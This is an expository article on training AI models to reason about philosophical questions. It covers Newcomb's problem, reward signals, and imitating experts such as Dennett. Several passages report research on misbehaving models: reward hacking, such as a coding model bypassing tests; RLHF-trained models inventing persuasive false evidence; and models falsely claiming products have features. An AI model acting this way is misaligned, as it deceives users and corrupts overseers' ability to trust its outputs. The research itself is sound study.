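# Training AI Systems to Reason Well About Philosophical and Conceptual Questions

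## What is being trained: conceptual questions, competence and reward

Large language models, which are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, have improved rapidly in mathematics and programming in recent years. In these fields, a second program can check whether an answer is right, and the developer can train the model on the result. Philosophy has no such check, because philosophers have not agreed on the answers to questions such as whether people have free will or what makes an act wrong, or on a procedure for finding them. A developer who wants a model to reason well about these questions has to reward some other sign of good reasoning. Candidates include examples and ratings from experts, written scoring criteria, debates between models and tests of consistency.

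### Conceptual questions

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call a question conceptual if nobody has realistic access to a correct answer or a widely accepted method for finding one, but people can still make progress by considering and debating arguments. Whether people have free will is one example. The definition excludes whether a chemical compound causes cancer, even while the answer is unknown, because scientists agree on what kind of study would settle it. It also excludes unsolved mathematical problems, because a proof would settle them.

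Many practical questions, such as which voting rule to choose, are only partly conceptual. Proof can settle whether a given list of desirable properties is self-contradictory, but which properties a voting rule ought to have is a conceptual question. Under approval voting, for example, each voter may support any number of candidates. A voter who likes both A and B but slightly prefers A, hates C and is confident that C will lose does best to vote for A alone. Anyone can work that out on paper, but how far such a vote departs from an honest one, and how heavily that should count against approval voting, remain open to argument.

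The second condition is important because, if arguments could not advance a question, there would be little to train except style. When Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, asked professional philosophers whether their field makes progress, 47 per cent answered "a little", 42 per cent "a lot" and 4 per cent "none", though a profession's opinion of itself is weak evidence. But Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, considers humans' record of evaluating "conceptual research" poor compared with their record in the natural sciences. He uses the term for work that people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it, such as philosophy, futurism and some political debate. Cooper and colleagues concede that philosophers have settled few of their large debates, but observe that both sides of a debate often recognise the same arguments as important.

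### Competence and eloquence

Philosophical competence is skill at finding, weighing and repairing arguments on conceptual questions. A competent reader notices when a word changes meaning partway through an argument, sees which premise an objection attacks, and can say how the argument would have to change to meet the objection. Eloquence, by contrast, is whatever makes a text persuasive or pleasing, whether or not its reasoning is sound.

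Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, found that language models did better at sounding persuasive than at winning under formal rules. They staged 192 debates on UK politics among 13 computer science students and nine set-ups built on GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, which are old models by now. Crowdworkers compared excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker, and the model set-ups took the top nine places. The researchers also ranked the debaters by a formal theory of dialogue, under which a speaker loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own. The models fell substantially on that ranking, and the students were competitive. The formal rules measure something narrower than good reasoning, since a speaker who rightly concedes to a strong objection loses. Still, the two rankings differ enough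 that a developer cannot use persuasiveness as a stand-in for success under the formal rules, or the reverse.

Competence is also distinct from agreement with the grader. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog proposes that philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, not on whether they reach the grader's own conclusions, unless a conclusion is so wrong that the reasoning must have been faulty. As Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges, this policy has a drawback. An ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might be equally competent, in which case more competence would not bring them closer to agreement or to the truth.

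Estimates of how good models are at philosophy are based largely on personal impressions. Carlsmith wrote in 2025 that leading models were better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, and Bentham's Bulldog considers them better than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students. Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley have since organised an *AI Philosophy Competition* for essays written mainly by AI, with David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and other philosophers as judges. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January.

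### Capability and disposition

A competent model may still fail to use its competence. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith therefore distinguishes the capability to do the sort of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection from the disposition to actually do it. For example, a model that can find the flaw in a user's argument but praises the argument anyway has the capability but lacks the disposition.

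Carlsmith says "human-like" rather than "correct" because he doubts that every philosophical question has one right treatment. For instance, there may be several defensible ways to extend existing moral concepts to the question of whether researchers may use pigs in medical experiments, and people may still care that an AI extends them in a way they recognise as their own. He expects sufficiently advanced AI to acquire the capability for human-like reasoning by default, since a system that outperforms humans at everything would outperform them at this too. He worries more about whether the AI will be disposed to use it, but adds that the capability could arrive too late to be useful, which would be a reason to train for it directly. In practice, a developer who sees a model's scores rise will often be unable to tell whether its capability or its disposition has changed.

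### Why people want this training

One motive for this training is to get help with AI safety research. Some of this work consists of strategies, descriptions of possible threats, and arguments that a planned system will not cause a disaster, and nobody can test all of these before having to rely on them. Carlsmith wants AI systems to share the work because human researchers are slow and scarce. Cooper and colleagues make a related case for speeding up progress in conceptual reasoning ahead of other skills, because it is likely to do good and may not be closely tied to a model's general capabilities.

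The other motive is that AI systems will themselves face decisions that depend on unsettled questions. Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. Brainwashing is plainly manipulative, but philosophers have no well-developed account of when, for example, emotional rhetoric stops respecting a person's autonomy. An AI can't avoid this problem by asking the user for guidance, because it has to choose how to word the question, and a highly capable AI might be able to predict that the user will answer yes to one wording and no to another. Honesty raises similar problems, and an AI's approach to decision theory could affect how it behaves in negotiations and conflicts.

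Carlsmith limits this argument. An AI does not need subtle philosophy to classify killing people or lying about its motives as unacceptable. Many philosophical mistakes do no permanent damage, and an AI in doubt can often ask a human. The need for good philosophical reasoning is greatest when an error would be hard to reverse and the humans involved could not understand the question well enough to answer it.

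### How developers train a language model

Training proceeds in stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The resulting base model can continue almost any text, and it has learned from both careful and careless philosophical writing. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers, and it learns to produce answers of that kind. Many developers add a stage of preference tuning. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, describes this stage as teaching taste against a learned judge.

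In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies scores instead of examples. The model being trained, called the policy, receives a prompt and writes several answers, each of which gets a score called the reward. In a common version of the method, the training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters so that answers scoring above the group's average become more likely and the rest less likely. The cycle repeats over many prompts. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) write the objective as choosing the policy's parameters θ to maximise the expected value of r(x, y), where x is a prompt, y is the policy's answer and r is the reward. An answer's quality affects training only through r, so a great deal depends on how the developer computes it.

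For mathematics and code, developers can use a verifiable reward, meaning a score from a reliable check, such as whether the answer matches the known solution, the program passes its tests, or a proof checker accepts the proof. For open-ended tasks, they usually replace this check with a judge model, a second language model whose verdict becomes the reward. The judge often works from a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria. Plesner and colleagues compare the judge to a teaching assistant who sometimes marks homework wrongly.

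Scoring errors allow reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting those errors while the quality the developer wanted stagnates or falls. A standard example is a coding model that passes the tests by bypassing them instead of solving the problem. Verma, whose handbook deals only with rewards that a program computes, reports a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. No program can check the conclusion of an argument about a conceptual question, so the score has to come, directly or indirectly, from the judgment of a person or a model. Eloquence can sway both, so it is an obvious thing for a policy to exploit.

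### Newcomb's problem as a test case

A single well-studied puzzle makes it easier to compare what different training signals would reward. One such puzzle is Newcomb's problem, from decision theory, the study of rational choice. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. The version here follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*.

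An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds 1,000 dollars, and an opaque box holds either a million dollars or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and the opaque box contains the million only if the predictor forecast that the agent would take that box alone. The agent knows all of this.

| Agent's choice | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
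|---|---|---|
| Takes the opaque box only | 1,000,000 dollars | 0 dollars |
| Takes both boxes | 1,001,000 dollars | 1,000 dollars |

The argument for taking both boxes is that the money is already in place, so whichever forecast the predictor made, the agent who takes both gets 1,000 dollars more than the agent who takes one. Decision theorists call this dominance. Taking both is also better under causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would cause. If q is the probability that the million is already in the box, taking one box is worth 1,000,000q dollars and taking both is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, which is more for every value of q.

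The argument for taking one box treats the choice as evidence about the forecast. Suppose the predictor is right 99 times in 100, whichever choice the agent makes. An agent who takes one box can then expect 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 dollars, while an agent who takes both can expect 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 dollars. Evidential decision theory, which uses these conditional probabilities, recommends one box. Taking one box has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent.

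One-boxers add that people who reason as they do end up richer. Causal theorists reply that the problem is unusual in that it rewards irrationality, and that every one-boxer who found the million could have had another 1,000 dollars. They say the same even if the predictor is certain to be right. Some philosophers look for a middle position, holding that a rational person who expected to meet the predictor would cultivate a tendency to take one box, although actually taking one box would still be irrational. The two sides agree about the payoffs and the arithmetic but disagree about whether the probabilities that guide a choice should reflect what the act causes or what it is evidence for.

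Work on Newcomb's problem also shows that arguments can improve while the conclusion stays in dispute. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells offer counterexamples to the causal dominance principle that the standard argument for two-boxing relies on. They then defend two-boxing with a different argument, which links rational choice to guidance and to maximising actual value.

Professional philosophers remain split on Newcomb's problem. Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to take the latest PhilPapers survey in October and November 2020, and 1,785 completed it. Of those, 714 skipped the question on Newcomb's problem or said they were insufficiently familiar with it. Among the remaining 1,071, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 31 per cent accepted or leaned towards one box, 39 per cent accepted or leaned towards two, and about 30 per cent gave some other answer. Specialists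 in decision theory favour two boxes by a much wider margin. These results don't establish which answer is correct. Bourget and Chalmers say it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth, and they make no claim that their results are a guide to it. A developer who rewarded the most popular answer would therefore be training a model to conform to prevailing opinion among philosophers.

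A grader can check some parts of an essay on Newcomb's problem, such as the payoffs, the expected values and what each theory recommends, but not the choice between the theories. A useful training signal would have to give a higher score to an essay that states one argument with its assumptions and answers the best objection, whichever choice it defends, than to a polished essay that ignores the other side. After half a century of published discussion, a model can also recite the standard arguments without understanding them, and small changes to the puzzle help to expose this. For example, if the predictor is right only half the time, both theories recommend taking both boxes, so a model that still defends taking one box by appeal to expected value has not done the calculation.

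## Why reinforcement learning needs a checkable signal

Reinforcement learning increases whatever the developer scores. On a conceptual question, at least part of the score has to come from the impression an answer makes on a person or a judge model. That impression depends on the answer's soundness, but also on its confidence, fluency and length, so enough training on it may make answers more plausible without making them more likely to be true.

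A program could provide part of the score for an essay on Newcomb's problem by checking its expected values, but only a reader can decide whether the essay's main premise is believable or whether its reply to an objection succeeds.

There is good evidence that people judge answers by more than whether the reasoning is sound. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers because they were assertive, flattering or long. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged whether an AI's answers were right and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. They accepted more answers when they saw the AI's reasoning or an explanation it wrote afterwards.

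Wen and colleagues distinguish three scores: what the developer wants, such as correctness; the verdict of a human evaluator with limited time; and the score used in training, usually a cheap automatic imitation of that verdict. On a factual question, researchers can establish correctness slowly and at some expense, then measure how far the other two scores have drifted from it. On a conceptual question they can't, because experts with unlimited time still disagree. The other two scores could therefore drift far from what the developer wants without the developer being able to tell.

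### How much soundness a score buys

A small model makes the argument more exact. Suppose that

score = soundness + style,

where style stands for everything else that moves the grader. Both quantities vary from answer to answer and follow normal distributions with an average of zero. Soundness has a variance of 1 and style has a variance of 3. If the two are independent their variances add, so the score has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. Soundness accounts for a quarter of the variance.

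For normal distributions, the expected soundness of an answer with score s is s multiplied by that share, or s/4. Suppose the developer keeps only answers that score 4, which is two standard deviations above the average. Their average soundness is 1 and their average style is 3. If the score had measured soundness alone, the same degree of selection would have produced an average soundness of 2. The developer therefore gets half the possible improvement in soundness, along with a large increase in polish, and sees only that the score has risen by 4.

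This result is milder than the argument suggests, because soundness still goes up. It goes down only if soundness and style conflict strongly. They might conflict if answers have a fixed length, for instance, because a vivid example could take the space needed to answer an objection. If their covariance is c, each additional point of score changes expected soundness by (1 + c) / (4 + 2c). The table gives the results for several strengths of conflict.

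| Correlation between soundness and style | Change in soundness per point of score | Change in style per point of score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.25 | +0.75 |
| −0.30 | +0.16 | +0.84 |
| −0.58 | 0 | +1.00 |
| −0.87 | −0.50 | +1.50 |

A mild conflict only reduces the benefit of selection. Selection starts to make answers worse when the correlation falls below about −0.58, and nobody knows what the correlation is for philosophical writing.

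In the same model, making the grader half as sensitive to style reduces the variance due to style from 3 to 0.75 and raises the share due to soundness from 25 to 57 per cent. Rubrics, judge models and debate can all be seen as attempts to reduce this sensitivity, though judge models have biases of their own.

Real training differs from this example, mostly in ways that make the problem worse. It repeats the selection thousands of times, and the policy may run out of ways to improve its arguments long before it runs out of ways to improve its prose. The normal distribution is also an optimistic assumption. If extreme style is much more common than extreme soundness, the highest scores will come almost entirely from style, and stricter selection will add almost nothing to soundness.

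### Experiments on people misled by trained models

Wen and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether this happens to human readers. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers collect people's ratings, train a reward model to predict those ratings, and then train the policy to score well on the reward model. They chose tasks with correct answers so that they could compare approval with correctness.

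In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. The researchers used two reward models, one trained on judgments of such arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare models. In the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that human evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program.

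Approval rose in all three set-ups while correctness barely changed. The last two columns of the table show the share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct, counting only problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
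| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and stopped contradicting itself when it defended a wrong answer. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied on tests, which the faulty programs often passed. As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness. These became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

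Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later examined the code and disputed the result in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* They found that the reward models in the reading task never received the passage, and the policy received only a short opening portion. In 86 to 88 per cent of cases, that portion did not contain enough information to answer the question, so the policy could only guess and then sound convincing. Fluri and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, supplying the whole passage, using the newer Llama 3.1 and having the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they kept the new model and prompts but withheld the passage again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model,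 and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

In a reply published with Fluri and colleagues' critique, Wen and colleagues say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because a person with a few minutes cannot check a long document either. They add that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts.

The critique considerably weakens the experiment as evidence about ordinary RLHF, where a competent developer would give the reward model the passage. It weakens the analogy with conceptual questions less, because no passage settles those and the grader has only the argument to judge. The repaired experiment is consistent with the analogy, since training improved accuracy a great deal once the reward model could compare each answer with a text that settled the question. But these were small models doing reading comprehension,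 and a philosopher judging an essay can test its reasoning in ways that a reward model without the story could not.

In a later experiment, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025, *Machine Bullshit*) simulated a shop in which an assistant helps a customer find a product with a particular feature. The assistant had private information showing that the cheapest product had the feature, showing that it didn't, or leaving this unclear. Before RLHF for immediate user satisfaction, Llama 3 claimed that the product had the feature in 11.8 per cent of cases where it was absent and 20.9 per cent of cases where this was unclear. Afterwards the figures were 67.9 and 84.5 per cent. The model's internal estimates of what was true changed much less than its statements did, so the training seems mainly to have weakened the connection between the two. Another language model classified the statements, so this experiment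 doesn't measure how many people would have believed them.

A human study in *RLHS* (2025) used the same kind of shopping task. Participants rated an assistant after talking to it and again after learning how their purchase had turned out. Models trained on immediate feedback scored slightly higher at first, but they averaged −0.16 after the outcome, compared with 3.71 for models trained on feedback that accounted for a simulated outcome. The remedy works because a customer eventually finds out whether the television has the promised feature, whereas someone persuaded by an argument about free will never finds out whether its conclusion is true.

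*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest match to the selection process in the numerical example. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with language models and reported their opinions before and after. To make some of the models more persuasive, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, they generated at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With open models, this increased the change in opinion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The gain in persuasion was smaller for models that large AI companies had already trained extensively.

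The falsehoods themselves do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasion rose with the number of factual claims in a conversation, and the models that made the most claims tended to be less accurate. This resembles the case in which soundness and style conflict, with the quantity of information in place of style. Hackenburg and colleagues could measure the loss of accuracy because political claims can be fact-checked. An essay packed with distinctions and references could impress a reader in the same way, but fact-checking could not measure how much worse its reasoning had become.

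### Plausibility as a test instead of a target

In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Wei Dai, a writer on AI and philosophy, compares training AI to do philosophy with training image generators to draw hands. The generators drew hands with four or six fingers for a long time, but Dai says this problem was always going to be solvable because anyone can see that a hand is wrong and developers can photograph as many good hands as they need. Philosophy is harder because people cannot easily tell whether the work is improving, cannot easily produce large amounts of good training material, and have no explicit account of what makes philosophical reasoning good.

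Dai goes further in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, writing that people "often can't recognize good philosophy" and citing as evidence the number of professional philosophers who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. A defender of two-boxing would draw the same conclusion from the number who take only one. If the problem has a correct answer, many trained philosophers find a mistaken argument convincing, whichever side is right. A developer who rewarded models according to graders' impressions of their essays on Newcomb's problem would get different models from different graders. Causal decision theorists would tend to find the dominance argument compelling and evidential decision theorists the expected-value argument, and both would probably prefer a fluent essay to an awkward one that made the same points.

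Dai has also argued that people who start out confused about philosophy can come to find incompatible philosophies highly plausible, such as analytic, continental or non-Western ones, depending on the path they take. Training an AI to maximise plausibility therefore gives little assurance that it will reach the truth. Dai tentatively prefers to train the AI without aiming directly at plausibility, to have an independent reason to expect it to be competent, and to use plausibility only as a test for errors.

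Readers' ratings can serve as a test of a model or as a target for training it, and the difference matters in practice. If a developer trains a model on other signals and then asks philosophers to read its essays, a bad impression is useful evidence that something went wrong, because the training hasn't taught the model to make a good one. If the developer instead uses those ratings as rewards, the model learns to produce whatever the readers like, and a good impression is then much weaker evidence that the essays are good. Repeatedly changing the training until the readers are satisfied has a similar effect, but more slowly.

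One objection is that every method of improving ideas selects for what seems good to someone. A philosopher working alone also keeps the thoughts that seem right and discards the others, and consistency checks just reward one kind of plausibility. On this view, the danger arises when the producer is more capable than the judge, which does not happen when a person thinks alone. This seems correct, but the judge then has to keep up with the policy as training makes it more skilled. Dai's proposal also has a weakness, since it depends on an independent reason to expect competence and nobody yet has a good one. Dai's answer is that researchers should first work out what philosophical reasoning is, a subject called metaphilosophy, but Dai reports little progress on it.

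### Missing considerations

An answer can also fail by leaving something out, and a grader's impression is a poor guide to this. For example, an essay on Newcomb's problem might defend taking one box without mentioning that the money is already in place. A reviewer who is shown the missing argument can confirm that it is relevant and that the essay should have dealt with it. But a reviewer who reports that nothing is missing has shown only that they didn't think of anything. A specialist would notice the omission in this case because Newcomb's problem is old, but when an essay makes a new argument about whether a planned AI system is safe, there may be no specialist who knows everything it should address.

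During training, a developer can reward a model for each relevant consideration it raises, because people can verify those one at a time, but has no comparable way to reward completeness. When a model reviews someone's work and reports no problems, the verdict might reflect a careful search, a careless one or a tendency to please, and the review may read the same in all three cases.

A developer could train a model hard to raise useful considerations and hope that it covers everything important, but no test would confirm that it did. Two lower standards are easier to work with. One is that the model should mention the considerations it already knows well enough to use elsewhere. The other is that it should miss no more than human researchers do. A developer could test the second standard by comparing the model's objections with those that several experts list independently. This would reveal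 objections that the experts raised and the model missed, but not objections that everyone overlooked.

Some mathematical answers can be checked conclusively. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that a fifth power cannot be the sum of fewer than five other fifth powers. Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin disproved it in 1966 with a computer search, which found that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Finding those numbers was hard, but anyone with a calculator can confirm them in a minute, and no further argument could rescue the conjecture. Formal proofs can be checked too. A proof checker rejects a proof with a missing step, so an accepted proof is complete as well as correct. The checker can't determine whether the formal statement captures what the mathematician cared about, which is a conceptual question.

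### Evaluating without an answer key

Philosophy has a weaker version of this advantage. Many people can see that a counterexample works even if they could not have invented it. Suppose a woman glances at a clock that reads three o'clock, and it is three o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. She has a true belief and a reasonable basis for it, yet most people who hear the story agree that she does not know the time. Carlsmith wants developers to exploit this gap between generating and evaluating by drawing on the best human judges, even for reasoning that no human could have produced. The gap is largest for single steps and counterexamples. It shrinks for long arguments and may disappear when judges must notice what an argument omits.

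The clock story also suggests that people know some things they cannot verify from outside. Few people doubt that the woman lacks knowledge, though no instrument confirms it. A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* argues more generally that when people come to agree that a problem is solved, their agreement is probably correlated with reality. Another commenter replies to Dai that humans are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. Both could be right, since shared judgments about simple cases may be fairly reliable while the impression made by a thirty-page argument is much less so. A developer who accepted both views would pay graders to judge small steps and clear cases, and would give less weight to their verdicts on whole essays.

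Carlsmith thinks that philosophy may still be harder to evaluate than other fields where direct tests are unavailable. Nobody in 2025 can check a forecast about 2027, but researchers can grade forecasts about next month, or forecasts made years ago, to learn which kinds of reasoning work. They can also use low-stakes deployments to test arguments that an AI system is safe. Philosophy, and ethics in particular, has no such substitutes. Researchers can record how opinion changes and where a consensus forms, but they then have to ask whether the consensus is right. A partial solution is to train on subjects that have checkable answers and hope that the skill transfers. For this reason, Carlsmith recommends training in logic, mathematics, law and forecasting, alongside examples of excellent philosophical reasoning and evaluation by the best available judges.

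## Imitating expert reasoning

A developer with examples of excellent philosophical reasoning can train a model on them with supervised fine-tuning, which needs no grader. No one judges during training whether the model's arguments are convincing, so it isn't rewarded for learning what convinces people. The developer still has to decide whose reasoning to copy.

### What the model learns to match

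*Native Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the standard definition. Each training example consists of a question x, an expert's reasoning z* and the expert's final answer y*. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to maximise

log π_θ(z*, y* | x),

which is the logarithm of the probability that the model would write exactly that reasoning and that answer. Because the model writes one token at a time, this is a sum with one term per token. Each term measures how strongly the model expected the expert's next token, given the question and everything the expert had written up to that point.

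The formula doesn't mention truth. The model learns what X would say, and it learns X's mistakes as readily as X's insights. Chris Leong, in *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, sees an advantage in training a model to predict what someone would say rather than what is true. A developer can check a prediction about a living person by asking that person, and a prediction about a dead one by holding back some of their writings and testing the model on those. It is also easier to collect reliable records of what someone said than of what is wise. And if the model did learn to fool its developers, fooling them about what X would say would probably do less harm than fooling them about the world.

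The formula also suggests why an author's style may be easier to copy than their judgment. Suppose a 3,000-token paper depends on one 30-token sentence in which the author rejects a premise. That sentence supplies 1 per cent of the terms in the sum, though perhaps more than 1 per cent of the error, because surprising words add more error. The author's vocabulary and way of introducing objections affect terms throughout the paper, so a model can improve its score a good deal before it learns when this author would reject a premise.

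### Papers, recorded reasoning and live cases

A finished paper supplies the answer y* but not the reasoning z*. The author has usually removed the abandoned first version and the counterexample that defeated it. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, explain that this is a problem for a model that reasons before it answers, because so many chains of thought could lead to the same answer that a training algorithm cannot add up all their probabilities. Fine-tuning on the answer alone teaches the model to produce the answer but not how to reach it. *Improving Language Models with Intentional Analysis* (2025) compared several ways of fine-tuning and found that the one without intermediate reasoning did worst, though copying a stronger model's reasoning did not reliably help either.

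Recorded reasoning, such as working notes, drafts or a transcript of someone thinking aloud, includes false starts, which may help with another difficulty that Cai and colleagues describe. During fine-tuning, the model always continues the expert's text, but in use it continues its own, mistakes included. A model trained only on published papers has had little practice at noticing mistakes partway through an argument. Recorded false starts provide some, although the expert's mistakes may differ from the model's.

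Carlsmith is most interested in examples of reasoning "in practice", where someone has to extend a concept or principle to a new case on the spot. He prefers these to the broader theoretical arguments of most academic papers because he expects AI systems to face new cases constantly. For example, a doctor might have to decide whether it is manipulative to describe a treatment's risks to a frightened patient in a reassuring tone. A record of the doctor's thinking would show which features of the case seemed important and where a general account of manipulation stopped helping, whereas a paper defending such an account would mention the case only in passing. People rarely write these records, so a developer would probably have to commission them.

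### Separate models for separate advisers

Leong's essay, which won a prize in a competition on automating wisdom and philosophy, compares four ways to build an AI that gives wise advice. Wisdom is broader than philosophical competence but similarly hard to score.

| Approach | Method | Leong's main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Fine-tune a model on each of several wise people | Getting enough good data, and permission to use it |
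| Direct | Train one model on human demonstrations and ratings of wisdom | The model learns to exploit the raters |
| Principled | Work out what wisdom is, then build an AI that advises accordingly | Nobody would finish in time |
| Scattergun | Train a model to pick suitable items from a fixed stock of wise sayings and anecdotes | The advice is disconnected and limited |

Leong favours imitation. The developer would start with a model trained on internet text and fine-tune it in stages, first on clean data, then on the desired kinds of output, such as articles and chat logs, and then on published philosophy and serious conversations. The next stage would use material from everyone the developer had identified as wise, and the last would produce a separate version of the model for each person. Because a wise person's records include jokes and idle talk, later stages might undo earlier ones,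 so Leong suggests labelling each text by type. Ideally, the developer would use no reinforcement learning.

The separate versions would then discuss a user's problem with each other and work out whose principles apply. Leong keeps them apart because principles that are wise within one system can be foolish when mixed with principles from another. Warren Buffett's advice on becoming wealthy and the Dalai Lama's on spiritual development may both be good, but an average of the two might help with neither. Similarly, in ethics, a blend of a Kantian and a utilitarian could accept a combination of premises that neither would defend.

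Leong argues against the direct approach on the grounds that wisdom makes reward hacking easier. It may take years to find out that advice was bad, and the wording of a question tends to reveal what the user already thinks, which makes flattery easy. Leong adds that users would trust an imitation less blindly than an AI sold as wise, since they could see the advisers disagreeing. Leong calls these assessments "hot-takes", and they rest on argument, not experiments.

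### Using philosophers as a black box

In *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (2013), Wei Dai considered a hypothetical AI powerful enough to determine the whole future, which would need answers to most of the open problems of philosophy. Its builders could solve the problems themselves and program in the solutions, but they would have to anticipate every problem the AI might face. Or they could program in a method for doing philosophy. In the "white-box" version of this plan, the builders understand philosophy well enough to write it as an algorithm. In the "black-box" version, the AI draws on the minds of human philosophers, and the builders never find out what philosophical reasoning consists of. Imitating expert reasoning is a black-box approach that uses a fine-tuned model in place of the philosopher's mind.

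Dai objected to the black box because people have trouble testing or repairing something they don't understand. If a copy of a philosopher gives a strange verdict on an unfamiliar case, the builders cannot easily tell whether it has had an insight or malfunctioned. Dai also thought the AI in such designs would need superhuman abilities before it could answer any philosophical question, so that nobody could test it safely beforehand. Dai thought the white box, which depends on progress in metaphilosophy, might be the most promising route.

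One commenter replied that the box would hold only people, as detailed computer emulations of their brains, and that others could test it in the usual way. Dai answered that cruder brain-inspired AI would probably arrive before such emulations. Developers now run little risk in testing a language model that weakly imitates a philosopher, which answers Dai's worry about safe testing. But a model trained on someone's publications is not that person's mind, so the commenter's reassurance does not apply to it.

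### The Dennett experiment

*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) describes the best-known attempt to copy a philosopher. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, a language model several generations behind current ones, on 15 books and 269 articles by Daniel Dennett, who wrote about consciousness, free will and evolution. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, and collected four of the model's answers to each without picking the best. They then asked 425 people to find Dennett's answer among the five, a task at which guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

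The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked his answer over the model's 51 per cent of the time, although the researchers had predicted 80 per cent. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs scored 48 per cent. The 98 ordinary participants averaged 1.20 correct answers out of five, where guessing would give 1. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own.

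The experts' result is more informative than that of ordinary participants, who had little idea what Dennett would say. People who knew his work well mistook a machine's answer for his about half the time, so the fine-tuned model had learned something specific about him. But it had learned his style better than his opinions, and Schwitzgebel and colleagues warn that its answers did not reliably express his views. The test also used short answers, which can sound like Dennett without containing an argument long enough to go wrong. Participants judged who had written the answers rather than whether they were sound. Even a perfect imitation would have shown only that the model reproduced Dennett's philosophy, which many philosophers reject.

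The experiment illustrates Leong's point about checking. There is no answer key for questions about free will, but the researchers could find out what Dennett would say about them by asking him. He died in 2024, so anyone building a new copy of him would have to rely on his writings.

### Imitation compared with reinforcement learning

Most comparisons between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning use tasks with checkable answers, and their results are mixed. According to *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026), fine-tuning smaller models on long records of reasoning gives competitive results without reinforcement learning. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter model whose reasoning kept improving during fine-tuning. Its developers take this as evidence that it was "not merely copying format". But these records come mostly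 from stronger models. Developers can discard mathematical records that end in wrong answers, but without a similar check for conceptual questions, fine-tuning would pass on the stronger model's bad habits along with its good ones.

Training on human-style expert solutions can even harm a model's performance. In *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), plain fine-tuning on a set of expert solutions made a small model worse, apparently because it copied long solutions word by word. The researchers got better results by dividing each solution into steps and rewarding the model for taking steps similar to the expert's, while letting it think in its own words before each one.

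Fine-tuning seems to teach the form of reasoning more reliably than its quality. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that first fine-tunes the model to set out its claims in a fixed order, then uses reinforcement learning to reward the claims that a program finds correct. *Pramana* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on reasoning laid out in the six phases of Navya-Nyaya, a classical Indian school of logic. The fine-tuned model produced readable, structured arguments without reinforcement learning, but a model can fill in all six phases and still reason badly in each.

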